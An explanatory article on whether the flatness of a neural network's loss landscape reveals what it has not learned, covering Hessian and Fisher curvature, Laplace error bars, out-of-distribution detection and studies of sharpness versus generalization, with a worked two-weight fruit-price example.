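# Does the flatness of a neural network's loss landscape show what the network has not learned?

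## The basic terms of flatness and uncertainty

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using its weights, the adjustable numbers set during training. The loss landscape is the network's average error on its training data, plotted as a surface over all possible weights. Training moves the weights downhill on this surface until they reach a low point, called a minimum. The surface around a minimum rises steeply in some directions and barely at all in others, and researchers call the minimum sharp or flat depending on how steeply it rises. They have hoped that networks at flat minima perform well on new data. They have also hoped that flat directions correspond to changes in the weights that the training data doesn't rule out, so that the shape could show which inputs a network has not learned about.

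### A network with two weights

A network with two weights is enough to show what the terms mean. Suppose a shop sells apples and pears without displaying their prices, and a network predicts the cost of a basket as w₁ × apples + w₂ × pears. The weights w₁ and w₂ are estimates of the price of an apple and the price of a pear. Every basket in the training data holds one apple and one pear and costs 2 euros.

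The training loss is the average error on these data as a function of the weights. Measured as half the squared error (the half simplifies the arithmetic), the loss is L = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Any two prices that add up to 2 give a loss of zero, such as 1 and 1, 0.50 and 1.50, or 5 and −3. Plotted over the two weights, the loss forms a straight valley with a level floor.

The gradient is the vector of first derivatives of the loss, one for each weight. It points in the direction of steepest increase, and training moves the weights the opposite way. On the valley floor the gradient is zero, so training stops at whichever point of the floor it reaches.

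The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. In the shop, all four of its entries are 1. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. Raising both prices by the same amount climbs the valley wall, where the eigenvalue is 2. Raising one price and lowering the other by the same amount follows the valley floor, where the eigenvalue is 0. A step of length r from the minimum along an eigenvector raises the loss by half the eigenvalue times r², which is r² up the wall and zero along the floor. A direction along which the training loss hardly changes, such as the valley floor, is called a flat direction.

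The data determine the sum of the two prices but not their difference. The network's predicted price for two apples therefore depends on where along the floor of the loss landscape training stopped, even though every point on that floor fits the training data perfectly.

### Measures of sharpness

A minimum is sharp if small changes to the weights can raise the loss a lot. Three measures of sharpness are common. The largest Hessian eigenvalue gives the curvature in the steepest direction. The trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, gives the total curvature. The third measure is the highest loss within a small radius ρ of the trained weights. At each step, the training method SAM (sharpness-aware minimization) searches for the weight change within such a radius that raises the loss most, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) describes ρ as the radius of this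 adversarial change. At a minimum and for small ρ, the largest rise in loss is about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue. A larger radius can also capture steep rises in loss farther away, which derivatives taken at one point miss.

In the shop the largest eigenvalue and the trace are both 2, because only one direction is curved. Elsewhere the two measures can rank networks differently, so a claim that one network is flatter than another means little unless it names the measure. If network A has one eigenvalue of 10 and network B has a hundred eigenvalues of 1, with all others zero, then A is ten times as sharp as B by the largest eigenvalue, but B is ten times as sharp as A by the trace. Researchers have not settled on one measure, and *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) lists some works that define flat minima by the largest eigenvalue and others that use the trace. The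 trace also has the weakness that negative eigenvalues cancel positive ones in the sum. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) touches on this when it limits the measure to Hessians whose eigenvalues are all positive.

The Hessian of a network with ten million weights would have a hundred trillion entries, so nobody writes it out. Software can still multiply the Hessian by a vector without storing the matrix, and these products are enough to find the largest eigenvalue and estimate the trace. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) uses a typical method for each. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian until it lines up with the dominant eigenvector, which yields the largest eigenvalue. The Hutchinson estimator draws random vectors v with entries of +1 or −1 and averages vᵀHv, where H is the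 Hessian. This average approaches the trace as more vectors are drawn. In the shop example, v = (1, 1) gives 4 and v = (1, −1) gives 0, and their average is 2, which is the trace.

Reparameterization changes a network's weights or their coordinates without changing its function, but it does change the ordinary Hessian. For that reason, *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) adjusts the Hessian for the size of the weights before measuring anything.

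### The Fisher matrix

Many methods replace the Hessian with the Fisher matrix, which measures how much the network's output distribution changes when the weights change. It is computed from the prediction gradient, the vector of derivatives of the output for one input with respect to the weights. For a basket, the prediction gradient is (apples, pears). Squared error is usually interpreted as treating the network's output as the mean of a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. Under that interpretation, the entry for weights i and j in the Fisher matrix for one input is the product of their two derivatives. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) averages these matrices over the training set to get the Fisher matrix of the dataset. For the shop, the result is a matrix of ones, identical to the Hessian.

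A small weight change d shifts the output distribution for an input by about ½dᵀFd, where F is that input's Fisher matrix. The shift is measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For common losses, including squared error and the cross-entropy used in classification, the Fisher matrix equals the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix. The Hessian has one more term, which multiplies the remaining training errors by the network's second derivatives. Sharma and colleagues argue that this term should be close to zero by the end of training. Substituting the Fisher matrix for the Hessian is therefore less safe when a network fits its training data badly.

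The Fisher matrix is useful in practice because its eigenvalues are never negative and computing it requires no labels. It averages over possible outputs, weighted by the probabilities the network assigns them, so a detector can compute it for a new input whose correct output is unknown.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data, and more data could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, which more data of the same kind cannot remove. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a ruler. If someone measures a table twenty times, each reading is still noisy, because the noise comes from reading the ruler. Its example of epistemic uncertainty is a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and a single cat. The classifier fails on many cats, and more cat pictures would help.

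Epistemic uncertainty shrinks when new data vary in a direction that the old data left flat, and the size of the training set is only a rough guide to whether they do. A million more baskets with one apple and one pear would not help the network learn the price of an apple, but one basket with two apples would be enough to determine it.

The output of a single trained classifier doesn't show whether its uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. An even split between "cat" and "dog" could come from a blurred photograph or from a breed missing from the training data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) explains that such a model's predicted probabilities express aleatoric uncertainty but make no allowance for error in the probabilities themselves. It represents epistemic uncertainty with a posterior, the probability distribution over models (here,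 over weights) after the training data are taken into account. In the shop example, if we have no prior opinion about prices, the posterior stretches along the whole valley floor. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian based on the curvature of the loss at the trained weights.

### Unfamiliar inputs and how detectors are scored

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source or class than the training data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and gave one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detectors. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if almost all of its probability lies where the training distribution has almost none. Their example is a picture of a car given to an animal classifier.

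Papers differ on which inputs count as OOD. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as familiar, because "dog" is still the right label, while Valdenegro-Toro counts dogs of a breed missing from the training set as OOD. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data and far-OOD inputs do not. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and birds, the benchmark's near-OOD images show other objects, such as bottles and apples, and its far-OOD images show digits, textures and scenery. For ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues could not separate near from far by meaning, so they sorted the test sets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them. Poor results on ImageNet-1K's near-OOD data are therefore partly due to how the test sets were sorted.

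An OOD detector gives each input a score, and a higher score marks the input as more likely to be OOD. Detectors are usually compared by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random OOD input scores above a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs score 0.5 and 0.9. The OOD input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

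An uncertainty score can have a high AUROC and still miss some inputs badly. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested it on pictures of clothing. His score was the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many classes. The AUROC was 0.97, but the network still confidently classified some of the clothes as digits.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positives. Its meaning depends on which inputs count as positive, and papers differ on this.

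- Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive. FPR95 is then the share of familiar inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs.
- The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), treats familiar inputs as positive, as does the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025). FPR95 is then the share of OOD inputs that slip through when the detector accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

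The two numbers can differ widely for the same detector. AUROC does not have this problem, because swapping the classes and reversing the score leaves it unchanged.

### The softmax baseline

The simplest uncertainty score uses only the probabilities a classifier already computes. Its last step, the softmax, exponentiates the raw score for each class and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities add up to 1. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses the largest of these probabilities as a measure of confidence and treats a low value as a sign that the example may be misclassified or out-of-distribution.

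This number is a poor estimate of the probability of being right. A digit classifier fed random noise had an average confidence of 91%. This is at least partly because the exponential turns small differences between raw scores into large differences between probabilities. The same number still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC depends only on ranking, and digits usually got even higher confidence than noise did.

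The baseline works less well when unfamiliar inputs are closer to the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger on the *Wall Street Journal* and found an AUROC of 0.80 for words from tweets but only 0.61 for words from blogs, whose style is nearer to a newspaper's. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in images. The baseline's AUROC was 0.91 on far-OOD data and 0.88 on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, and 0.85 and 0.76 for ImageNet-1K. The best method they applied to the same trained ImageNet network raised the near-OOD figure only to 0.78, though it reached 0.96 on far-OOD data. A score that needs the curvature of a whole network has to improve on the baseline enough to justify the extra computation.

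### Three meanings of "not learned"

Saying that a network has not learned something can mean that the data do not determine the prediction, that the input is unlike the training data, or that the prediction is wrong. These are different properties, but people easily confuse them.

The basket with two apples costs 2 euros at prices of 1 and 1, but 1 euro at prices of 0.50 and 1.50. Both pairs of prices fit the training data equally well, so the data don't determine what the basket costs.

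A basket with fifty apples and fifty pears is unlike anything in the training data, but the model predicts a cost of 100 euros at every point on the valley floor. The prediction is therefore fully determined within this model. If the shop gives a discount on large orders, the prediction is wrong, and moving along the valley floor would not reveal the error.

A prediction can also be wrong on a familiar input. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified about 5% of its test images, which came from the same source as its training images, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 80%. They therefore treated detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs as separate problems.

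Hofman and colleagues give a practical reason to keep the meanings of uncertainty separate. They compared uncertainty measures on three tasks that loosely match those meanings. No measure was best on all three, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about the others. Total uncertainty, computed with the same loss that graded the answers, was best for declining to answer where an error is likely. Mutual information, which grows as models drawn from the posterior disagree about the predicted probabilities, was best for OOD detection. A measure of whether those models disagree about the top class was best for choosing which examples to label next.

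### Four quantities that share a name

Researchers use "flatness" or "sensitivity" for at least four different quantities. Sharpness of the trained model is the curvature of the training loss at the trained weights. An input's reach into flat directions is the part of its prediction gradient that lies along directions in which the training loss is flat. Per-input curvature is the curvature of the loss on one input alone, with respect to either the weights or the network's internal features. Disagreement under random weight changes is how much the predictions for one input vary when noise changes the weights.

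The shop is simple enough that all four can be computed. The last row gives the standard deviation of the predicted cost when independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each price.

| Quantity | One apple, one pear | Two apples | Fifty of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of the trained model (largest eigenvalue) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reach into flat directions | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
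| Per-input curvature (largest eigenvalue) | 2 | 4 | 5,000 |
| Disagreement under random weight changes | 0.14 | 0.20 | 7.07 |

Sharpness is the same in every column because it is one number per model. Used alone as a detector, it would give every input the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5. It may still be useful for comparing two networks.

Only the reach into flat directions identifies the two apples as the one basket whose cost the data do not determine. Per-input curvature and disagreement are both far larger for the fifty-fifty basket, because its fifty apples multiply any change in the price of an apple by fifty. Disagreement also depends on the noise. If the noise moves the prices only along the valley floor, with the same standard deviation of 0.1, the spread becomes 0.14 for the two apples and zero for the fifty-fifty basket.

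The example favors the reach score because its network is linear and has one exactly flat direction. In a real network, the eigenvalues mostly decrease gradually from large to tiny, so someone has to decide how small a curvature counts as flat.

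## How training-loss curvature becomes an error bar on a prediction

The Laplace approximation needs no cutoff between flat and curved directions. It gives every direction in weight space a spread, which is narrower where the training loss curves more. It then calculates how much the prediction for each input varies across that spread, and this variation is the prediction's error bar. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) put error bars of this kind on the weights and outputs of neural networks.

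The fruit shop example can illustrate the calculation. The model still predicts the cost of a basket as w₁ × apples + w₂ × pears. There are now two training baskets, (1, 1) and (2, 2), written as (apples, pears), with recorded costs of 2 and 4 euros. Each recorded cost differs from the true cost by a random error with variance 1.

### From the training loss to a distribution over weights

By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a set of weights is proportional to the likelihood (the probability of the training data given those weights) times the prior (the probability of the weights before any data arrive). Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

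−log posterior = −log likelihood − log prior + constant

Both terms are familiar from ordinary training. If the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, the first term is half the squared error, summed over the training examples. For a classifier, it is the cross-entropy. If the prior is a Gaussian centered on zero with variance 1/a in every direction, the second term is ½a‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This is the weight decay penalty that engineers often add to the loss to keep the weights small. Training with this penalty therefore searches for the peak of the posterior, the most probable set of weights.

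The number a is the prior precision, which is 1 in the shop example. Zero is the usual first guess for a network's weights, though a strange one for the price of an apple. This guess pulls the estimates down slightly, so training ends at 0.91 euros for each fruit instead of 1.

The loss in this derivation is a sum over examples, not an average, so its weight relative to the prior grows with the amount of data, as it should. Sharma and colleagues start from an average Fisher matrix, so they multiply it by the number of training examples before adding the prior.

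The posterior of a neural network has a complicated shape, so the Laplace approximation keeps only its curvature at the peak. Let d be a change from the trained weights. To second order, the change raises the penalized loss by

½dᵀ(H + aI)d

where H is the Hessian of the summed training loss and I is the identity matrix. The aI comes from the weight decay penalty. There is no first-order term, because the gradient of the penalized loss is zero at its minimum. Undoing the logarithm gives a probability proportional to exp(−½dᵀ(H + aI)d). This is a Gaussian centered on the trained weights, and its covariance matrix is (H + aI)⁻¹.

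In the shop, the basket (1, 1) contributes a matrix of ones to H and the basket (2, 2) contributes a matrix of fours, so every entry of H is 5. The eigenvalue is 10 for raising both prices by the same amount and 0 for raising one while lowering the other by the same amount. Adding the prior precision of 1 and inverting gives variances of 1/11 and 1. Both variances were 1 before training, so the two baskets reduced only the first.

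Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, split the covariance of any network in the same way. The variance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is 1/(λ + a). Where λ is zero, this is 1/a, the variance of the prior. Under the approximation, the likelihood is constant along such a direction, so multiplying the prior by it doesn't change the prior's shape.

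Large networks have many of these directions. Sharma and colleagues point out that the rank of the Fisher matrix, the number of directions with any curvature, can't exceed the number of training examples times the number of outputs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, so the limit is 500,000. If we use the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian, a network with ten million weights trained on CIFAR-10 has at least 9.5 million directions that keep the prior's full spread.

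### From weights to a prediction

A spread over weights becomes a spread over predictions through the prediction gradient g. A small change d in the weights changes the prediction by about gᵀd. If d has covariance (H + aI)⁻¹, the variance of the prediction is

gᵀ(H + aI)⁻¹g

This formula treats the network as a linear function of its weights near their trained values, which is called linearized Laplace. Sampled Laplace instead runs the original network with weights drawn from the Gaussian, and can give quite different results.

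For a basket, g is the basket's contents. The variance is 2/11, or 0.18, for the basket (1, 1). For (3, 3) it is 18/11, or 1.64, because tripling the basket triples any error in the predicted cost, which multiplies the variance by nine. The input (1, −1) means buying an apple and returning a pear, so its cost is the difference between the two prices. The training data contain no information about this difference, so the variance is still 2, as it was before training.

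With error bars of one standard deviation, the predictions are 1.82 ± 0.43 euros for (1, 1), 5.45 ± 1.28 for (3, 3) and 0 ± 1.41 for (1, −1). The error bars cover only epistemic uncertainty. The next recorded cost will also contain noise with variance 1, so its total variance is 1.18 for (1, 1).

The same formula can be written as a sum over the Hessian's eigenvectors, each contributing the squared component of g along it, divided by λ + a. A flat direction therefore widens the error bar only if the prediction depends on it. Suppose the model had a weight for the price of bananas, which the shop never sells. The training loss would be completely flat along that weight, but no basket's error bar would change.

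Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, credit the formula to MacKay but write it without a separate prior term, so each contribution is divided by λ alone. In the shop, that would make the variance for (1, −1) infinite. In a network, an eigenvalue of 0.0001 instead of 0.001 would make its contribution ten times as large, although the difference could easily come from numerical error. With a prior precision of 1, the same difference would hardly matter. Madras and colleagues argue that near-zero eigenvalues are also informative, because they indicate that the data leave some predictions undetermined. Their detector uses only the directions with near-zero eigenvalues and does not divide by the eigenvalues.

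The prior variance of the prediction is ‖g‖²/a, and the data remove a fraction λ/(λ + a) of this variance along each eigenvector. In the shop example, the fractions are 10/11 and 0. Their sum, 0.91, is the effective number of parameters that the data determine, out of the model's two weights. This quantity also appears in MacKay (1991), *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*.

### Why an input's own curvature is not enough

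After training, the variance of the prediction for the basket (1, −1) is eleven times that for (1, 1). This difference disappears if the calculation leaves out the training data. The trace of the loss curvature on a single basket is the sum of the squared quantities in the basket, which is 2 for both. Adding independent noise with variance 1 to each price also gives both predictions a variance of 2.

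The table also includes a single apple, (1, 0). Because the noise variance and the prior precision are both 1, the second column also equals the trace of the per-input curvature and the variance under equal noise in all directions.

| Basket (apples, pears) | Variance before training | Variance after training | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.18 | 9% |
| (3, 3) | 18 | 1.64 | 9% |
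| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.55 | 55% |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The score that Sharma and colleagues use makes the combination explicit. They multiply the Fisher matrix of the new input by the approximate posterior covariance and take the trace. For squared error with noise variance 1, this gives the variance formula above, and it works for classifiers too. (Their version gives the training curvature twice as much weight relative to the prior as the derivation here. It ranks inputs as if the prior precision were half as large.)

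The last two columns of the table can differ on which input is more uncertain. The data do not determine the price of an apple, but the error bar for one apple is narrower than the one for three of each fruit. The prior limits how much the price of one apple can vary, while the small remaining error in the sum of the prices triples for the larger basket. The variance indicates how many euros the prediction might be off by. The share remaining comes closer to measuring what the network has not learned, since it does not depend on the size of the basket.

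### Flat training loss and steep loss on a new input

The claim that flat directions hold what a network has not learned is compatible with the claim that the loss is sharper on unfamiliar inputs. This is because the first claim is about the training loss and the second is about the loss on the new input.

The input (1, −1) fits both claims. Raising the price of apples and lowering the price of pears by the same amount leaves the training loss unchanged, so the training loss has zero curvature in this direction. The loss on (1, −1) alone is ½(w₁ − w₂ − y)², where y is the recorded cost, and its curvature in the same direction is 2. This curvature is nonzero because the prediction depends on the price difference, which the training data does not determine.

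Training on the new input would add its curvature to that of the training loss. Adding (1, −1) to the training set changes the eigenvalues of H to 10 and 2 and reduces the variance for that input from 2 to 0.67.

But the loss can also curve sharply on an input whose prediction the data determine well, such as the basket with fifty apples and fifty pears, and only slightly on one whose prediction they leave open. For example, if the shop sold fruit by weight, exchanging a tenth of a pear for a tenth of an apple would give a curvature of only 0.02, even though the data don't determine what the exchange would cost. The Laplace approximation doesn't predict in general that trained networks have a sharper loss on unfamiliar inputs, so this has to be tested by experiment.

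### What the error bar assumes

In the shop example, the error bars are exact, given the noise and the prior, because the model is linear and both distributions are Gaussian. Calculating error bars for a neural network this way requires four more assumptions.

The trained weights have to be at a minimum of the penalized loss. If training stops early, the gradient isn't zero and the Gaussian is centered in the wrong place. The Hessian may also have negative eigenvalues. With an eigenvalue of −3 and a prior precision of 1, the formula gives a variance of −½ in that direction, which is meaningless. Using the Fisher matrix avoids negative variances, but the weights still aren't at a minimum.

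The loss also has to be roughly quadratic across the whole region the Gaussian covers. This is hardest to guarantee in flat directions, where the Gaussian is widest. Suppose the training loss rises by the fourth power of the distance along some direction. Its second derivative at the minimum is zero, so the approximation treats the direction as flat. With a prior precision of 0.01, the standard deviation there is 10. At that distance the loss has risen by 10,000, so the Gaussian gives substantial probability to weights that fit the training data badly.

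The prior matters most for inputs where the data have little influence on the variance. At (1, −1) they have none, and the variance is 2/a, so a prior precision of 0.01 would make it 200 and a precision of 100 would make it 0.02. The choice of prior can also reverse a ranking. With a precision of 1, (1, −1) has a larger variance than (3, 3), but with a precision of 2 its variance is smaller, at 1 compared with 1.5. A detector based on variance would then flag the larger basket, (3, 3), first.

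MacKay's framework sets the strength of weight decay, a, from the data. It compares values of a by their evidence, which is the probability of the training data averaged over all the weights that the prior allows. For recorded costs of 2 and 4 euros, the evidence is highest when a is about 0.53, which raises the variance for (1, −1) to 3.8. This is less arbitrary than picking 1, but the training data still give information only about the sum of the prices. Using the same a for their difference assumes that the prior is equally wide in both directions, which the data cannot test.

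Finally, the model class has to contain a good description of the world, because the error bar covers only the alternatives that the model can express. Suppose the shop might charge a fixed fee for a bag. Adding a weight for the fee, with the same prior as the prices, raises the variance from 0.18 to 0.33 for (1, 1) and from 1.64 to 1.93 for (3, 3). The training data are the same, and the original model's variance was lower only because it had no weight for a fee. Neither model's error bar accounts for a possible discount on large orders.

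MacKay (1992) raised this problem in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, which uses Bayesian uncertainty to choose the most informative data to collect next. He warned that his selection criteria depend on having the correct hypothesis space and that this might be their main weakness. The Bayesian evidence can help expose a bad assumption, since MacKay found that it correlated well with performance on new data when the model suited the problem. But it is one number for the whole model, so it can't show which inputs have error bars that are too narrow.

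## Sharpness of the trained model and its performance on new data

Like the Bayesian evidence, sharpness is one number for a whole model, but it might show which of two networks has learned more. According to the flat-minimum hypothesis, if two networks fit the same training data equally well, the one at the flatter minimum will usually perform better on new data.

The hypothesis is useful only if minima differ in sharpness. In the fruit shop, all minima are equally sharp because the model is linear, so the Hessian is the same everywhere on the valley floor. The loss is exactly as flat at prices of 1 and 1 as at prices of 5 and −3. In a deep network, the weights of different layers multiply one another, so curvature varies from one minimum to the next.

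The condition that the training data be the same also matters. Suppose the shop adds a basket with two apples to its original basket of one apple and one pear. The data now determine both prices, so the network learns more, but its minimum also becomes sharper, with the eigenvalues of the average training loss rising from 2 and 0 to about 2.6 and 0.4.

### Why flat minima might perform better

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) argued that flat minima correspond to simple models. Storing a network means rounding its weights, and at a flat minimum coarse rounding hardly raises the training loss. If the curvature along one weight is 100 times smaller, the rounding error can be ten times larger for the same rise in loss, which saves about 3.3 bits. A network with a short description can memorize fewer chance details of the training data. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did not think flatness alone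 was enough, as *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) notes. They also wanted the minimum to be equally flat for each weight.

PAC-Bayes bounds provide another argument. They limit the average loss on new data when random noise changes the weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use such a bound in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

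noisy loss on new data ≤ training loss + average rise in training loss under noise + 4√((KL + ln(2n/δ))/n)

Here n is the number of training examples, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the noisy weights and a prior. For small Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the average rise in training loss is about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian. A flatter minimum therefore lowers the bound if the other terms stay the same.

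But the last term can be very large. For example, a network might have ten million weights and 50,000 training images. If the noise vector is a tenth as long as the weight vector, and the prior is a Gaussian centered on zero with the same spread as the noise, the divergence is 500 million and the last term is about 400. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound doesn't limit it. Researchers can tighten such bounds by choosing the noise and the prior more carefully. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) describes another kind of bound, which covers all sufficiently flat minima at once, but lists it for only a few simple architectures.

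Even a valid bound may not identify the better of two networks. For example, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) note in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that bounds based on the VC dimension, an older measure of a model's capacity, suggest that a smaller value is better, but the opposite is typically true in experiments. The hypothesis therefore needs experimental support too.

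### Batch size, correlations and SAM

Keskar and colleagues (2016) compared networks trained with different batch sizes (the number of examples used to compute each training step). Small batches tended to lead to flatter minima and lower test error, as Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) recount in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. But the batch size could have affected sharpness and test error separately, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

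Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained many small image classifiers with different settings and tested how well more than 40 measures of complexity predicted performance on new data. Sharpness measures were among the best predictors, according to *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021). Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) criticized the protocol because a measure could have a high average correlation with test error and still rank networks wrongly whenever one particular setting changed.

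*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) turned the hypothesis into a training method, SAM. Each step computes the gradient, moves the weights a distance ρ uphill on the loss, and computes the gradient again there. It then restores the original weights and updates them with the second gradient. This takes two gradient computations per step instead of one.

SAM often improves test accuracy, which many researchers took as support for the hypothesis. But a method designed to find flat minima can also help for other reasons. In the shop example, SAM's uphill move is at right angles to the valley floor, so SAM would approach the floor along the same line as ordinary training and give no information about the difference between the two prices.

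### Sharpness in modern networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the hypothesis on larger networks and on networks already trained on other data. They used adaptive sharpness, which allows larger changes to larger weights and so removes the effect of many rescalings of the weights. They compared it with test error using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the sharper of two networks always has the higher error, as the hypothesis predicts, and −1 if it always has the lower error.

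They first examined 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors between 21.8% and 37.2%. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, depending on the version of the sharpness measure. In one version, the flattest networks tended to have the highest error.

They also examined 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed for their final training. The copies performed almost equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their error rates ranged from about 45% to 95% on one part of HANS, a test designed to expose shortcuts such as relying on shared words. The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04, so sharpness did not indicate this large difference in what the networks had learned.

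These networks were larger than those in earlier studies, and many had not reached a training error near zero. To check whether this explained the result, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets (a type of convolutional network) and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. Among ResNets trained with the same alterations to the training images, flatter networks performed better. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 with one version of adaptive sharpness and −0.36 with another. For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

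The learning rate η, which multiplies the gradient in each training step, is part of the explanation. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, a step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, the distance grows with every step, so training can't settle at that minimum. In the shop, where λ is 2, the learning rate has to be below 1. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) adds that gradient descent on the full dataset drives sharpness up to about 2/η, while the noise from small batches typically keeps it lower.

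Sharpness therefore partly reflects the learning rate. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness also fell as the learning rate rose. Flat networks will tend to perform better than sharp ones when a high learning rate improves performance, and worse when it harms performance.

The best measure of sharpness also depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed this with a linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. A small sum suggests good performance on new data when only a few inputs matter, while a small maximum is a better indicator when many inputs matter about equally. Across 200 such models trained on a problem where few inputs mattered, average-case sharpness had a correlation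 of about 0.8 with test loss. Nobody knows which measure is best for a vision transformer trained on photographs.

### Flat minima that only memorize

A weaker hypothesis is that the flattest networks all perform well, even if some sharp ones do too. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) tested this in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, using a problem simple enough for proofs. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative. The measure of sharpness is the trace of the Hessian.

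If the hidden units have no bias (a constant added to a unit's total input), all the flattest networks that fit the training data perform well on new data, given enough training examples. The number needed grows only slightly faster than d. If the units have biases, some of the flattest networks act as lookup tables, with one hidden unit for each training example.

A unit turns on for only one example if its weights equal that example's numbers and its bias is −(d − 1). Its total input is then 1 for that example and −1 or less for every other input. A unit without a bias can't do this, because if it is off for one input, it is on for the input with all signs reversed.

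With 30 numbers per input and 100 training examples, such a network would fit the training data perfectly and be wrong on all of the other billion or so possible inputs. It would output zero for each of them because every hidden unit is off. Small changes to the weights leave the units off, so the prediction gradient is also zero. The linearized Laplace error bar would therefore be zero for exactly the inputs the network has learned nothing about.

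Other networks with biases solve the problem perfectly and are equally flat, so sharpness does not distinguish the two kinds. SAM failed to find a good solution in this case. Wen and colleagues also tested networks with a simplified form of layer normalization, which rescales the hidden units' outputs together. The flattest of these networks again included lookup tables, but SAM found networks that performed well on new data, so something besides low sharpness must have led it to them.

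Han and colleagues (2025) tried to test whether flatness causes better performance on new data by changing it during grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data long before it performs well on new data. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found that the quantity they used as a proxy for flatness can differ between two networks with identical predictions, and that training on it can then change those predictions in different ways. In Opazo's CIFAR-10 experiments, this kind of training could suppress performance on new data, but the evidence that it specifically delayed the improvement after memorization was less consistent.

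### Sharper networks with better results

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* found that its best networks were often among the sharpest. The study trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from ten sets of initial weights, using six training recipes for each set. The table gives average results for four of the recipes.

Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, computed over groups of predictions with similar confidence. It is zero if the two match in every group, so that, for example, 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right. The Fisher–Rao norm combines curvature with the size of the weights, and a higher value means a sharper minimum. Training accuracy is the test accuracy plus the reported gap between the two.

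| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on corrupted images | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 72.0% | 0.186 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.108 | 66.3% | 0.11 |
| Altered images | 99.0% | 88.6% | 0.077 | 68.8% | 3.94 |
| Altered images and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 0.014 | 71.4% | 5.57 |

The best network was about 170 times as sharp as the worst one by this measure. SAM, a method meant to find flat minima, raised the Fisher–Rao norm both with and without altered images.

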